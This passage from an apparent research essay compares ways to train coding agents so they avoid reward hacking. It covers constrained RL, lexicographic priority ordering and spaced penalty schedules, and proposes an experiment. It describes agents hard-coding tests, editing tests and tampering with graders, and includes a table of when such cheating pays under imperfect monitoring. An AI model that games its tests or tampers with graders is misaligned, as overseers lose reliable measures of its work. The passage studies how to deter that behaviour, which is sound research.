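*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) combines the two approaches. It uses a fixed penalty weight but applies it only to the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. An agent over the limit is therefore penalized at a constant rate for additional harm. While the average stays within the limit, even a grave violation incurs no penalty.

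Constrained training with GRPO has had mixed results. It improved compliance in the driving experiment, but Dong and colleagues found that it left their models more harmful than before training in all six comparisons. For Qwen3-8B, harm in the hazardous disk-space tasks was 99.1 percent, almost the same as with ordinary GRPO. The hazards in their tasks were hidden and rare, which may have made the limits harder to enforce.

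### Ranking the tiers without weights

Lexicographic training optimises objectives in strict order of priority. For the coding agent, it would first minimise tampering, then test editing, then hard-coding, and only then maximise reward. No amount of reward could make up for a higher rate of tampering, so the developer would not need to estimate gains or fit the tiers under a cap.

In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) developed methods for training agents on objectives ranked in strict order of priority, and proved that these methods reach the right policy under certain conditions. No rate of violations counts as acceptable, so the agent has no limit to stay within. If it can't avoid every violation, it chooses the least serious one, and if it can't reduce the gravest violations at all, it works on the next objective. At a simulated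 road junction, agents crashed about as often as a random driver whichever method they were trained with, but those trained with the lexicographic methods still got better at reaching their destination.

A strict order of priorities can lead to absurd choices. Suppose one plan completes 90 percent of tasks with a 0.02 percent chance of tampering, and another completes none with a 0.01 percent chance. An agent that ranks avoiding tampering first would choose the second. Skalse and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance within which two options count as equal. A tolerance of 0.1 percentage points would let the agent choose the first plan, but it would also let the agent raise the chance of tampering by up to that amount to gain reward.

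Each tier also needs its own rank in the order of priorities. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an agent that minimises the expected number of rule violations before it considers reward. Since every violation counts as one, this agent would choose one grave violation over two minor ones. *SPA* (2025) applies a strict order of priorities to language models but ranks only two objectives, such as harmlessness above helpfulness.

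One of the proofs by Skalse and colleagues requires the agent to try every action in every situation repeatedly. A language model that has never tampered with its grader does not meet that condition. Their policy gradient version enforces the order through adjustable multipliers, so it can have the same delays as constrained training. *LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that other lexicographic methods either need hand-tuned thresholds or work only in discrete settings, and proposes a policy gradient method meant to avoid both problems.

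For the coding agent, a developer could reasonably combine a fixed schedule of properly spaced penalties with separate limits on how common each tier's violations can become. The scheduled penalties are minimums, and a tier's penalty rises if its violations exceed the limit. A strict ranking is more useful for comparing finished models, because the developer can count the violations in each tier and doesn't have to express the ranking in a training signal.

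### An experiment that changes only the spacing

Existing experiments on penalty size mostly report how much cheating remains, not how serious it is. In *Countdown-Code*, for instance, larger flat penalties reduced a model's cheating from 38 to 15 percent on one set of programming problems and from 14 to 3 percent on another.

A better test would train copies of one model on the same tasks, with penalties that have the same average but different spacing. Suppose the three kinds of cheating gain 1, 1.5 and 2 on an ordinary task, and the monitor catches each kind half the time. Of every 1,000 tasks, 600 are ordinary, 300 are difficult (each kind gains 1.2 more than on an ordinary task) and 100 are very difficult (2.2 more). The table shows what an agent that maximises average reward would do.

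| Penalties for hard-coding, test editing and tampering | Difficult tasks | Very difficult tasks | Violations per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5, 6.5, 6.5 | Complies | Tampers with the grader | 100, all tampering |
| 5, 6.5, 8 | Complies | Hard-codes a test | 100, all hard-coding |
| 8, 6.5, 5 | Tampers with the grader | Tampers with the grader | 400, all tampering |

The agent complies on ordinary tasks under all three schedules. The first two should produce the same number of violations, so recording only the total would show no difference between them. The reversed schedule tests whether the agent responds to the penalties or habitually chooses one kind of cheating.

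Researchers could start with the programming environment that Wong and colleagues released. Its only loophole is overwriting the tests, so they would need to add the other two and adjust how much reward each brings. A simulated monitor that misses half of all violations at random would keep the detection rates equal.

The training method should subtract the group's mean reward without dividing by its spread. Repeating the experiment with standard GRPO, which does divide by the spread, would then show how much this reduces the spacing between penalties. Each kind of cheating must also be common enough at the start of training for the penalty to affect what the model learns. Pilot runs could check this and identify tasks that should be replaced because they are too close to a threshold. Under the flat schedule, for example, tampering on a difficult task is only 0.05 short of being worthwhile.

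Researchers should record the rates of each violation and of honest successes throughout training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), for example, charts how often each penalised behaviour appeared at each of 200 training steps. The final test should use new tasks, and true labels instead of the monitor's flags. Each schedule would also need several training runs, perhaps ten, as Wong and colleagues used, because even thousands of attempts by one trained model reflect only one training run.

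The researchers could also give the same tasks to models trained under each schedule. This would separate switching from the deterrence of minor violations, which Iyengar's data did not fully allow. If models tamper under the flat schedule and hard-code under the spaced one on the same tasks, the spacing has changed which violation they choose.
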